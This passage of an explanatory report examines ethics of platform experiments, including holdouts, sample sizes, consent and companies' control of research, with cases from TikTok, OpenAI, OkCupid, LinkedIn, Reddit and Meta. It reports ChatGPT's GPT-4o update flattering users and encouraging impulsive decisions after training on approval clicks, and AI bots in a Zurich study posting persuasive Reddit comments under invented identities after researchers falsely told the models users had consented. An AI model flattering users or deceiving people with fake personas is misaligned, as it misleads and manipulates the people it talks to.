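No court has ruled on whether either kind of test was lawful. Nasca's parents sued TikTok in 2023, but a judge dismissed their case after the company invoked Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what others post. An appeal is pending. TikTok agreed in September 2026 to pay Alabama up to $300 million in a similar case, and Meta has settled with nearly every state on terms that include a clause about testing.

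### The GPT-4o update

TikTok's holdout kept some people on an old version for months. OpenAI had the opposite problem in April 2025, when it moved everyone to a new version after a small test had gone well. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, told them what they wanted to hear, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

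Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains a model by rating its answers and adjusting it to produce more like the highly rated ones. The April update added ratings from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before releasing the model, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It then ran A/B tests on a small number of users, whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use also looked good. Some expert testers, who talked to the model at length to judge its behavior, reported that it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the model because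 users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattering answers do well on that measure. The training had the same weakness because it had used the same kind of click. Adding users or running the test for more weeks would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The programmer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to put the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the testers' judgment. That's a fair criticism, but testers often report that something feels off, and a company that stopped for every such report would release very little. A sensible rule would be to delay a launch when an expert raises a doubt, until someone has built a test for it.

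OpenAI stopped quickly once it saw the problem. It watched early use over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI then committed to treating behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early phase that users could choose to join. These are the company's commitments to itself, and outsiders can't easily check them.

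Fortune reported in February 2026 that users who had grown fond of GPT-4o protested when OpenAI prepared to retire it altogether, partly because they found its successor cold. OpenAI said 0.1 percent of its users, perhaps 100,000 people, used the model daily. Taking away a version that some people rely on can distress them, so a reviewer of a chatbot experiment should also ask how the experiment will end.

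### How many people a test needs

The smallest change that a team wants to detect largely determines how many people a test must include. A common rule of thumb for two equal groups is

n ≈ 16 × variance / (effect squared)

where n is the number of people in each group and the effect is the difference in averages. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) derives it from a longer formula, in which 16 stands for 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. The rule assumes that the two groups vary equally and that one user's behavior doesn't affect another's, which is only roughly true on a social network.

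The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people use an app for an average of 60 minutes a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ) also of 60 minutes. To detect a 1 percent change in use, or 36 seconds a day, a company needs 16 / 0.01² = 160,000 people per group. To detect a 0.1 percent change, or 3.6 seconds a day, it needs 16 million. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes that halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. A company might still want the finer measurement, because 3.6 seconds a day across 150 million users adds up to 150,000 hours a day.

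A holdout needs fewer people than the rule suggests because the company compares it with everyone else. When that other group is much larger, the holdout needs about 8 × variance / (effect squared) people, so detecting a 0.1 percent change would take a little over 8 million.

Suppose the old version adds a risk of serious harm of 1 in 100,000 per person per year. Nobody in the holdout would notice a risk that small, but across 15 million people it would harm 150 in a year. The table applies the same invented rates to three sizes of holdout on a platform with 150 million users.

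| Holdout | People | Smallest change in use it can detect | Extra people harmed in a year | Average time until one extra person is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 0.08% | 150 | 2.4 days |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 0.23% | 15 | 24 days |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 0.7% | 1.5 | 8 months |

Cutting the holdout from 10 percent to 1 percent reduces the harm tenfold but makes the measurement only about three times less precise. A reviewer can use the last column to set the duration. If the company wants the expected number of people harmed to stay below one, a holdout of 15 million can last about two days and one of 150,000 eight months.

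Testing whether a safeguard works may take far fewer people. Suppose that 2 percent of users fall into a filter bubble in a given week without the safeguard and 1 percent do with it. About 2,400 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. If bubbles were a hundred times rarer, it would take about 240,000 per group. Both numbers are small fractions of the 15 million people in TikTok's holdout. TikTok's real rates aren't public, so this example doesn't prove that the holdout was too large for its safety purpose, but a group of that size makes much more sense for measuring tiny changes in use.

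Rare harms are hard to detect. If 10 people in 100,000 come to serious harm in a normal year and the old version raises that to 11, the test needs about 17 million people per group for a whole year to detect the increase. In a holdout of 1.5 million, the 15 extra cases would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in the 150 expected. A company that waits for a clear difference in deaths or hospital admissions will also get its answer only after the harm has happened. Small holdouts expose fewer people to harm but can't reveal rare harms directly, so the team has to watch for more common warning signs, such as a feed that fills up with videos about suicide or a rise in searches for self-harm.

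The same arithmetic applies to a release. If all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had used the flattering model for four days, their exposure would have totaled about 5.5 million years of use, over a third of what 15 million people in a holdout accumulate in a year. At the invented rate, 55 people would have come to harm. Actual exposure was lower, since many people don't use ChatGPT every day.

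Shortening each user's stay in an experiment may not reduce total harm if the company keeps refilling the group. A 1 percent holdout that takes in new people every week exposes 1.5 million people at any moment, just as a fixed one does. If risk is proportional to time, the expected harm is the same 15 people a year. If each additional week is riskier than the last, as is probably the case when a feed reinforces the behavior it responds to, weekly rotation does reduce harm. But it also hides slow effects. A seven-day test could not have found the delayed drop in activity in Facebook's clickbait holdout.

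### Deciding when to stop

Companies already have stopping rules, but mostly to protect their products. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a method used at Spotify. A team names success metrics that it hopes to improve and guardrail metrics that must not get worse by more than a set margin. A release needs good evidence that every guardrail is within its margin, and a significant decline in any metric counts against the release. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the team that wants to release the change, because a guardrail that the test was too small to measure does not pass.

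A reviewer could adapt this directly by making a safety measure one of the guardrails. It is harder to decide what should happen when a guardrail fails. *AgentX* (2026) describes an AI agent that judges live A/B tests of a recommendation system and returns a verdict to keep, extend or discard the change. Severe deterioration blocks a change outright. Moderate deterioration sends it to human review, where it can still go ahead if the gain is large enough to justify the losses elsewhere. That is reasonable when the guardrail is loading speed. But if the guardrail is the number of teenagers seeing self-harm videos, someone outside the team that wants the gain should decide, because the company benefits while the teenagers are harmed.

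Checking an experiment's results repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Ten looks at the data, each with a 5 percent threshold, raise the overall chance to about 19 percent. Sequential tests correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) combines such a test with a gradual release, in which the system gives the feature to more users as long as monitoring finds no harm. The paper reports that the method controls false alarms and still has reasonable power to detect real problems.

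For safety, a reviewer may want to accept more false alarms than a statistician would like, because a company that stops a harmless test by mistake loses only some data. At the invented rate, letting a 15-million-person holdout run one week too long would harm about three people. A sensible plan would therefore set a loose threshold for stopping on signs of harm, a strict one for declaring success, and a fixed end date in case neither is met.

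A holdout also needs a rule for stopping once the team has solid evidence that the safeguard works. The plan should have to state any other purpose for withholding it after that point. Nobody outside TikTok knows what it learned or when, but if it learned in the first weeks that breaking up clusters protected people, it had little safety reason to continue the holdout for half a year.

### The case for withholding a safeguard

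A company that turns on a safeguard for everybody can only compare results before and after, and too much else changes in that time. Defenders of holdouts argue that without a comparison group nobody learns whether the safeguard works, and that a useless one may stay in place for years while everyone assumes the problem is solved.

Safeguards can also do harm. *Predictive Response Optimization* acknowledges that abuse hurts some users and that overly aggressive defenses hurt others. A filter on sad videos might cut a lonely teenager off from the people who understand them best. Some of the videos in Nasca's feed were about suicide awareness or were testimonials from suicide survivors. Such videos may help some viewers, though probably not in the volume he received. So TikTok could have been genuinely unsure at the start whether the new feed was better for everyone.

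Medical ethicists call this real uncertainty equipoise, and it is the usual justification for assigning patients to treatments at random. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) applies the idea to software that estimates patients' risks to guide their care. Hospitals may be in equipoise when they first introduce such a tool. Afterwards, withholding it from some patients needs another justification if it has proved better, and there is no argument for using it if it has not.

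That reasoning suggests that the ethics of a holdout depend on when it is run. When a company first tries a safeguard on 1 percent of users, 99 percent go without it, and hardly anyone calls this wrong. A year later, withholding it from only 10 percent may be wrong, because the company has had time to find out whether it works. TikTok's remark about "the original experience" is a good defense of an early test, because users in the control group are no worse off than they were the month before. The defense weakens once the company has given the safeguard to 90 percent of its users and could easily extend it to the rest.

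A lawsuit filed in Delaware in July 2026 over two young people's deaths compares such testing to relaxing the seatbelt standards in a child's car seat to see if more people will buy it. The comparison is unfair to an early test, because decades of evidence support seat belts and a new ranking rule may have none. It is much fairer to a test whose main remaining purpose is to measure how much safety measures reduce engagement.

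The one good reason to withhold even a proven safeguard is to keep it accurate. Clinical prediction tools lose accuracy as patients and treatments change, and because doctors act on the predictions, the records of treated patients no longer show what would have happened without the tool. A hospital can correct the tool by using a holdout, a small group of patients treated without it. Filters for harmful videos probably lose accuracy too, as slang and formats change, so a platform could justify a small, recurring holdout that excludes minors and is used to keep the filter working. The right size and frequency are still partly guesswork. *SQR* (2018), a framework for safely expanding experiments to more users, left open when a long-term holdout is worthwhile and how to run it.

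Placebos are harder to defend. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (2024) notes that placebo-style A/B tests may be ethically questionable because they deny some people the treatment, and that in medicine IRBs regulate such trials. Patients in those trials also normally know that they may get the placebo. A fake "Algo Refresh" button would have had some scientific use, because it separates the effect of a changed feed from the effect of feeling in control. But the people who pressed it had shown that they wanted a different feed, which made them a particularly bad group to give a placebo.

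A company can learn some of what a holdout would show without exposing anyone to risk. The Wall Street Journal used automated accounts to measure how quickly a feed narrows, and a company could run thousands of such accounts with and without a safeguard. These accounts can't show how people feel or whether they come back, but they could show whether the safeguard breaks up clusters at all. A company that tested this first would need fewer real people, for less time, to answer the remaining questions.

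## Consent, notice and the right to opt out

After a reviewer judges how risky an experiment is, someone has to decide what to tell the people in it. Most platforms tell them nothing beyond the terms of service. Stronger forms of notice and consent take up users' time, and some change the result of the test. The choice therefore depends on the risk and on whether knowing about the test would change how people behave.

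### Terms of service and general notice

Hardly anyone reads a platform's terms of service, and those who do learn at most that the company may use data for research or testing. Accepting the terms is therefore poor consent, though it doesn't distort the results, since people who don't know about a test can't change their behavior because of it. Michelle Meyer defends a good deal of company experimentation in her chapter of the handbook edited by Selinger and colleagues, but she considers the content of a standard agreement nearly irrelevant to the ethics. The lack of meaningful consent hardly matters for a test of button colors, because few users would want the company to ask them.

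Meyer instead proposes a separate, clearly labeled set of research terms, with a short quiz that users must pass once. The company would explain in these terms that users may see different versions of a page and that it compares how long they stay or what they click. Ethicists call agreement to a described range of future studies "broad consent", and the revised Common Rule allows a form of it for research on stored data and tissue.

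This kind of general notice should barely affect results, because users still don't know which test they are in. It is also practical, since it takes one screen at sign-up. Its weakness is that users can refuse only by not using the service. Meyer thinks companies may normally set such conditions, as long as they are not unconscionable, but she concedes that clear terms offer little choice when a company has a monopoly or all its rivals demand the same. Someone who needs a professional network to find work has nearly as little choice.

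### Opting out and opting in

An opt-out lets people leave the experiments without leaving the service. Mozilla's Firefox browser has had one since at least 2017. A setting, on by default, lets Mozilla run studies, and a page in the browser lists them. A social network could easily copy this. In *Unexpected expectations* (2019), Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler concluded from public comments on the Facebook emotion study that even an opt-out could meet some of the objections.

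An opt-out usually distorts the results only slightly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new feed adds 3 minutes of use a day for 95 percent of users and would reduce use by 1 minute for the 5 percent who have opted out. The test will show a gain of 3 minutes, when the true average across all users is 2.8. An opt-in can distort the results much more, because most people never change a default. If only 20 percent join, and the feed adds 3 minutes for them but reduces use by 1 minute for everyone else, the test will still show a gain of 3 minutes when the true average is a loss of 0.2. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the people who joined.

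There may also be too few volunteers. The hypothetical platform from the earlier sample-size calculation has 150 million users. It needs about 320,000 people in total, or one user in 470, to detect a 1 percent change in use, and 32 million, or more than one in five, to detect a 0.1 percent change. Requiring users to opt in therefore works for tests of large changes but mostly rules out measuring very small ones.

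Users care more about whether they are included by default when the subject is private. In December 2016 the note-taking service Evernote announced that selected employees could read users' notes to check its machine learning, unless users opted out. After protests, Evernote switched to asking for permission first, according to Meyer. The genetic testing company 23andMe required buyers to accept product research, but let them refuse the use of their individual data in studies meant for general knowledge.

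### Telling people afterwards

Debriefing means telling subjects after a study what the researchers did and why. Because it happens after the test, it works well where advance notice would spoil the result, although it could make users more suspicious in later tests. A company can do it easily because it already has a record of who saw which version. Hallinan and colleagues report that after the emotion study became public, users had no way to find out whether Facebook had altered their feeds, and that one of the researchers received many emails asking.

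Debriefing users after every test would be impractical. A Bing user in 15 tests at a time would get about 390 messages a year if each test lasted two weeks. A platform could instead send individual messages after sensitive tests and list the rest on a page in each user's settings. Debriefing is still a poor substitute for consent when a test could cause serious harm, because users can't refuse a test that has already ended.

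### Asking first

Specific consent means telling people a particular study's purpose, length and risks, and that they can leave. Meyer argues that it can't work for continual A/B testing because a consent form at every visit would drive users away, and describing a behavioral test in advance would bias the result, often in ways that can't be corrected. For example, someone who has just read that a feed may make them sadder will probably watch their own mood.

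Her argument is convincing for thousands of routine tests, but much less so for the few that deal with mood, health or loneliness. OpenAI and MIT obtained explicit consent for their month-long chatbot trial by recruiting and paying participants. This gave them a less typical group of people, of whom only 39 percent finished. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests that health researchers who test messages through social media advertising use a website they control for sensitive topics or possibly deceptive designs, so that they can obtain consent or debrief people at the end.

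### Parents and minors

Federal research rules normally require a parent's permission before a child joins a study, along with the child's agreement, called assent, if the child is old enough to give it. One parent's permission is enough for a minimal-risk study, but riskier research that offers the child no direct benefit generally needs both parents' permission. These rules don't bind a platform that pays for its own tests. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act does bind platforms. With some exceptions, it requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13, but it doesn't regulate experiments or cover teenagers.

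A platform often doesn't know who a user's parents are, or even that the user is a minor. Asking parents for permission also skews the sample, since teenagers whose parents don't reply probably differ from the rest and may well include those most at risk. An invitation to a test of self-harm content could also reveal to the parents what a teenager has been watching. For reasons like these, an IRB may waive parental permission where it would not protect the child, as with neglected or abused children, if another safeguard takes its place.

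Platforms that already link teenagers' accounts to a parent's can use that link to ask the parent for consent. For research on sensitive subjects, they could exclude known minors from tests on the live service and study the same question with families they recruit.

### When a board may waive consent

Under the Common Rule, an IRB can let researchers proceed without consent if the study meets five conditions. Take an ordinary ranking test, in which a platform spends two weeks showing 1 percent of its adult users a feed that places friends' posts somewhat higher, and records clicks and time spent.

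| Condition for a waiver | The ranking test |
|---|---|
| The study carries no more than minimal risk | Probably met, unless the change promotes distressing material |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | Met if volunteers or advance notice would give a wrong answer |
| If the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use anything else | Easy to satisfy: analysts can use coded records without the key |
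| The waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare | Met, unless the test overrides a setting or breaks a promise |
| Where appropriate, subjects receive further information afterwards | Depends on the company, which rarely tells anyone |

Meyer thinks much company research would qualify for a waiver, and for a test like this she is probably right. The hardest condition to meet is practicability. A federal advisory committee has advised that convenience, cost or speed alone should not determine whether it is met, so a company that argued only that pop-ups are a nuisance would have a weak case. The condition on rights and welfare would probably rule out a waiver for the placebo version of TikTok's "Algo Refresh" that New York alleges.

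A board can also alter the consent requirements instead of waiving them. It might approve a notice that tells people they are in a study of the feed but leaves out what has changed.

*Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability to encourage COVID-19* reports an experiment in six countries that used Meta's advertising tools to compare messages encouraging vaccination. The University of Texas at Austin's review board found the study exempt, and the researchers did not seek consent because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals. The messages were mild, so the decision seems reasonable, but the same reasoning would excuse testing a harmful message without consent.

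### OkCupid's false match scores

The dating site OkCupid gives each pair of users a match percentage based on their answers to questions. In July 2014, a month after the outcry over Facebook, co-founder Christian Rudder published a blog post about experiments the site had run. In one, OkCupid told pairs with a 30 percent match that their match was 90 percent, to find out whether the score reflected real compatibility or worked mainly by suggestion.

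Much of the effect of a high match score came from suggestion. People sent more first messages to those they were told were good matches, and the chance that a first message led to a real conversation rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent. For pairs who really were a 90 percent match and were told so, it was about 20 percent.

Facebook left out posts without telling users, whereas OkCupid gave people false information about their matches, which they had come to the site to find. A general notice about "different versions" would not prepare a user for that. Unlike Facebook, though, OkCupid debriefed users by telling them their correct scores when the test ended. An IRB might well have approved a short test with that debriefing, since telling people beforehand would have defeated the test's purpose. It might also have asked for a smaller gap between the true and false scores, because some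 people could have spent an evening with a poor match on the site's recommendation.

Rudder defended the practice, arguing that every website experiments on its users. Two Maryland law professors tried unsuccessfully to apply their state's research statute to OkCupid, and no regulator seems to have penalized the company for the test.

### LinkedIn's weak ties

In September 2022 *Science* published an analysis of experiments on more than 20 million LinkedIn members. Karthik Rajkumar of LinkedIn wrote it with four co-authors, including Sinan Aral of MIT and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford. The experiments varied "People You May Know", the feature that suggests new contacts. It suggested more weak ties (people with whom a member had little in common on the network) to some members and more strong ties to others.

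The first wave, in 2015, covered over 4 million people, and the second, in 2019, covered about 16 million. Over the five years, members made about 2 billion new connections and took 600,000 new jobs. Weaker ties led to more job moves, but only up to a point. Moderately weak ties, as measured by shared contacts, helped most, and strong ties worked better in less digital industries.

The finding was valuable because sociologists had argued since the 1970s about whether acquaintances help people find work, with little experimental evidence. It also means that a random draw affected some members' chances of getting a new job. In 2015 LinkedIn could fairly say that nobody knew which suggestions were better, but by 2019 it could have examined the results of the first wave.

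LinkedIn had not told members about the tests. When the *New York Times* asked, the company said it had acted consistently with its user agreement, privacy policy and member settings, and denied that it had experimented on members. It did not name an ethics board. Because LinkedIn ran the tests to improve its own recommendations, a university board would probably have considered only the later analysis of the data, much as Cornell's did with Facebook. The tests drew some criticism in the press, but no regulator appears to have acted.

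LinkedIn could easily have given members a general notice that it tests its suggestions, since knowing this would hardly change whom a person adds. It could have offered an opt-out just as easily, though members might reasonably have wondered which test group they were leaving.

### The University of Zurich's comments on Reddit

Researchers who did not work for the platform ran the third experiment. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison, a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts to see whether the replies could change people's minds. Researchers checked each comment before posting it.

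AI bots posted more than a thousand Reddit comments under invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black opponent of the Black Lives Matter movement, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers falsely told the AI models that the users had given informed consent, iAfrica reports, presumably to keep the models from refusing. In a draft of the findings, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by how often people marked their view as changed.

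The researchers who secretly tested AI-generated comments on Reddit users told the moderators only afterwards. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the team argued the work could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI, and said a university ethics committee had approved it.

Calling the Reddit study "approved" overstates the ethics committee's role. The university told Ho (2025) that the ethics committee of its arts and social sciences faculty had reviewed the wider project, on using AI to reduce political polarization, in 2024. The Reddit study was one of four in that project. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. It advised the team to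 justify the method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The researchers did not follow the advice, and they were not required to, because the committee's opinions are not legally binding. In the US, a review board can stop a study covered by the Common Rule by withholding approval.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported on April 28 that the university at first stood by its approval. A day later, Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the team had ignored the recommendations. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter review. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The team decided not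 to publish.

Telling each user that a comment came from an AI would have ruined the measurement, but the team could have asked the moderators for permission or asked them to post a notice that research was under way on the forum. It could also have measured persuasiveness without posting anything on Reddit, as OpenAI had already done by showing testers its models' replies to posts from the same forum.

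### What people object to

Hallinan and colleagues read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles to study the reaction to the Facebook experiment. They chose comments partly because surveys miss people who refuse to take part in research. One group of commenters disliked the idea of any experiment on a site they used to keep up with friends and family. Another was angry to learn that an algorithm chose which posts they saw, a practice that began long before the study and continued after it. A third mocked anyone who had expected better of Facebook, and a fourth saw nothing wrong with the experiment.

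Hardly any commenters weighed the possible benefits, and consent through terms of service was unpopular. People who comment on news sites are not typical, and the articles came only from British and American outlets, so the analysis can't show how common each view is. But it suggests that commenters had two different complaints, one about experimenting and one about what Facebook did to the feed.

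Psychologists have tried to separate these complaints by running experiments. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Some read that the director prints the steps on every doctor's badge, some that the director hangs a poster in every room, and others that the director assigns patients at random to one method or the other. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

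The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged only 2.74. The team found the same pattern in most of the nine subjects it tried, including blood pressure drugs, self-driving cars and retirement plans, and among health care workers as well as the public. Basic income was the exception. For retirement plans, 19 percent objected to each plan and 37 percent objected to a test of the two.

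Lack of consent seems to be part of the reason people object more to an experiment than to a single policy. No version of the story mentioned consent, so the people affected were not asked in either case. Yet in the four studies where Meyer and colleagues sorted people's written reasons, 18 percent of those who read about an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy. They call this inconsistent. The difference may be partly reasonable, because people expect managers to make decisions for them but may not expect to serve as a source of data.

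In the six studies of *Critical Condition*, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people accepted a company's experiment whenever they accepted every policy it tested, even if the experiment involved deception or lacked consent. When people found one policy unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy itself.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, also objected to the statistics behind Meyer's finding. Suppose 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 percent, but a trial comparing them is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if nobody dislikes experiments. The fair comparison is between the experiment and each person's less-liked policy. Meyer's participants had each rated only one policy, so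 Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings from different people, using a correlation they had measured in a new sample of 99. In the seven topics they reanalyzed, the aversion disappeared, with an average rating of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less-liked policy. They also thought the hospital and drug scenarios had design flaws. In the hospital scenario, only the experiment showed a director withholding a possibly life-saving measure from some patients. In the drug scenario, only the experiment showed a doctor who was unsure how to treat patients and might be running a medical trial illegally.

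To address the statistical point, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below even their less-liked policy. About a quarter objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But 37 percent ranked the experiment best of the three, so opinion was divided.

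Later replications have not settled whether people have a general aversion to experiments. Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies from 2023 by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis. One was an exact copy of an earlier study and found the aversion again. The other six used different wording, more response options and participants from several countries, and found no general aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the six versions changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered, and that some of the measures did show aversion.

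People may also be more willing to choose an experiment than to judge it the best option morally. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans how a program should encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39 percent called a randomized test the most moral option, but 61 percent said they would choose it. In another group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 households, 72 percent chose the test. However, participants were choosing for other people, and some stood to earn money from what the test revealed. The study therefore does not show how people feel about being subjects without knowing it.

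None of these scenarios involved a news feed or a chatbot. The most useful idea for platforms comes from Simonsohn, who advises companies in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments*, an interview about the research, to ask a sample of users before a test whether they would accept each version if everyone received it. Users would almost certainly have rejected OkCupid's false scores. They would probably have accepted LinkedIn's suggestions, but the 20 million people in that test still would not have been told about it, and some of them would have wanted to know.

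## Who controls the results

Even users who have agreed to an experiment usually have no right to learn what it found. The company decides what to study, whether to finish the study, and who sees the findings, even among its own managers. US law requires drug companies to list most clinical trials on a public register and post the results, but no such duty covers tests of a news feed or a chatbot. As a result, the public mostly hears about unwelcome findings through leaks and lawsuits.

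Nearly all the detailed cases concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta employed many researchers, had a large leak in 2021 and has since had to hand over internal documents in several lawsuits. Plaintiffs' lawyers quote the most damaging lines they can find. Other platforms may look better only because fewer of their documents have come out.

### Choosing the question

In 2022 or 2023, some of Meta's researchers tried to find out which research questions the company's lawyers would still allow. Their messages became public in October 2026, in the federal litigation over social media and young people. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, quotes them in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026). One researcher complained that "Legal is trying to block or redesign the Youth Social Emotional Trends Study", a project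 with the University of Chicago. The researchers asked whether the lawyers would approve the study if it covered only social support and positive outcomes, and whether they could follow young people over time if they left out Facebook and Instagram.

The exchange closely matches one of four documents that a judge in Washington reviewed privately. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, describes lawyers trying to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. Meta called the four documents "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Meta's response addresses the destruction of evidence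 but not the researchers' complaint that they could not collect it.

Former employees made a similar complaint about virtual reality. On September 9, 2025, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had both researched Meta's headsets and virtual worlds, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted research on children's safety. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that four staff members had given Congress documents. The four alleged that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm, and that lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using the devices. Sattizahn described a home visit in Germany where a teenager said adults in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. He said his superiors then ordered the team to delete the recording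 and the notes.

Meta replied that any such deletions would have protected minors' privacy. It also said that it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety, and that its critics had used a few examples to create a false story. The privacy argument has some merit, because a company that collects a young child's data without a parent's consent generally has to delete it. But the team could have kept an anonymous note that a child under ten had been sexually propositioned. The number of approved studies also doesn't show which studies the lawyers rejected or changed.

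### Design bias

A company can also allow a study but choose a design that will probably produce results it likes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this design bias. It can happen without fraud, and the researchers may not notice they are doing it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that heavy use of an app lowers people's mood by 0.05 points a month on a ten-point scale, and that mood recovers at the same rate once they stop. After two years, heavy users are 1.2 points worse off. The company then pays some of them to quit for two weeks and compares them with others who continue. Those who quit regain about 0.02 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the rule of thumb for sample sizes gives about 120,000 people per group to detect so small a gain. A study with 1,000 per group will almost certainly report no significant effect, even though the app does harm and the published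 paper contains no false statements.

About 45 people per group would be enough to detect the full two-year difference, if researchers could find people who had never used the app and assign half of them to start. They rarely can, because almost everyone already uses the popular platforms. Asking users to take a short break is therefore sometimes the only practical experiment, and choosing it doesn't prove anything about motive. There is more reason for suspicion when a company turns down a long study that its own researchers want to run.

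What a study measures matters as much as how long it runs. X, then called Twitter, tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the study counted sharing only after a note had appeared, by which time most of the sharing had happened. The notes changed behavior, but they could have done little to reduce the total spread.

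Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compare statistical thresholds. Meta researchers who looked for benefits to wellbeing accepted results with up to a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. In the joint studies of the 2020 election, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. That result passed the usual 5 percent threshold before correction for testing many outcomes (p = 0.015), but not after (0.076). The contrast is weaker than it looks, because different teams ran these studies. Correcting for many outcomes is also good practice, so the 10 percent threshold is the one that needs justifying.

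It is more worrying when a company leaves out data it has. In a project that Meta runs with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, four outside labs will receive data about teenage users but may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had studied this and found that content close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of the feeds of teenagers with body image problems and 3.3 percent of other teenagers' feeds. Protecting teenagers' privacy is a good reason to be careful with such data, but without it the labs can't find harm from particular posts.

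### Stopping a study: Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The public learned of the study on November 21, 2025, from an unredacted filing by lawyers for US school districts that are suing Meta and other platforms. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, reported that after the study Meta called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

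Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. According to the later version of the Reuters report, published in Carrier Management (2025), one staff member privately insisted that the conclusions were valid. The school districts allege that Meta nevertheless told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

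Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. People who take a break from Facebook know they are taking one. If they already believe Facebook is bad for them, they may feel better, or say they do, for that reason alone. Researchers call this an expectation effect. According to Legal Reader, Stone said Mercury was a pilot meant to find out whether the design could overcome this problem, and that it could not.

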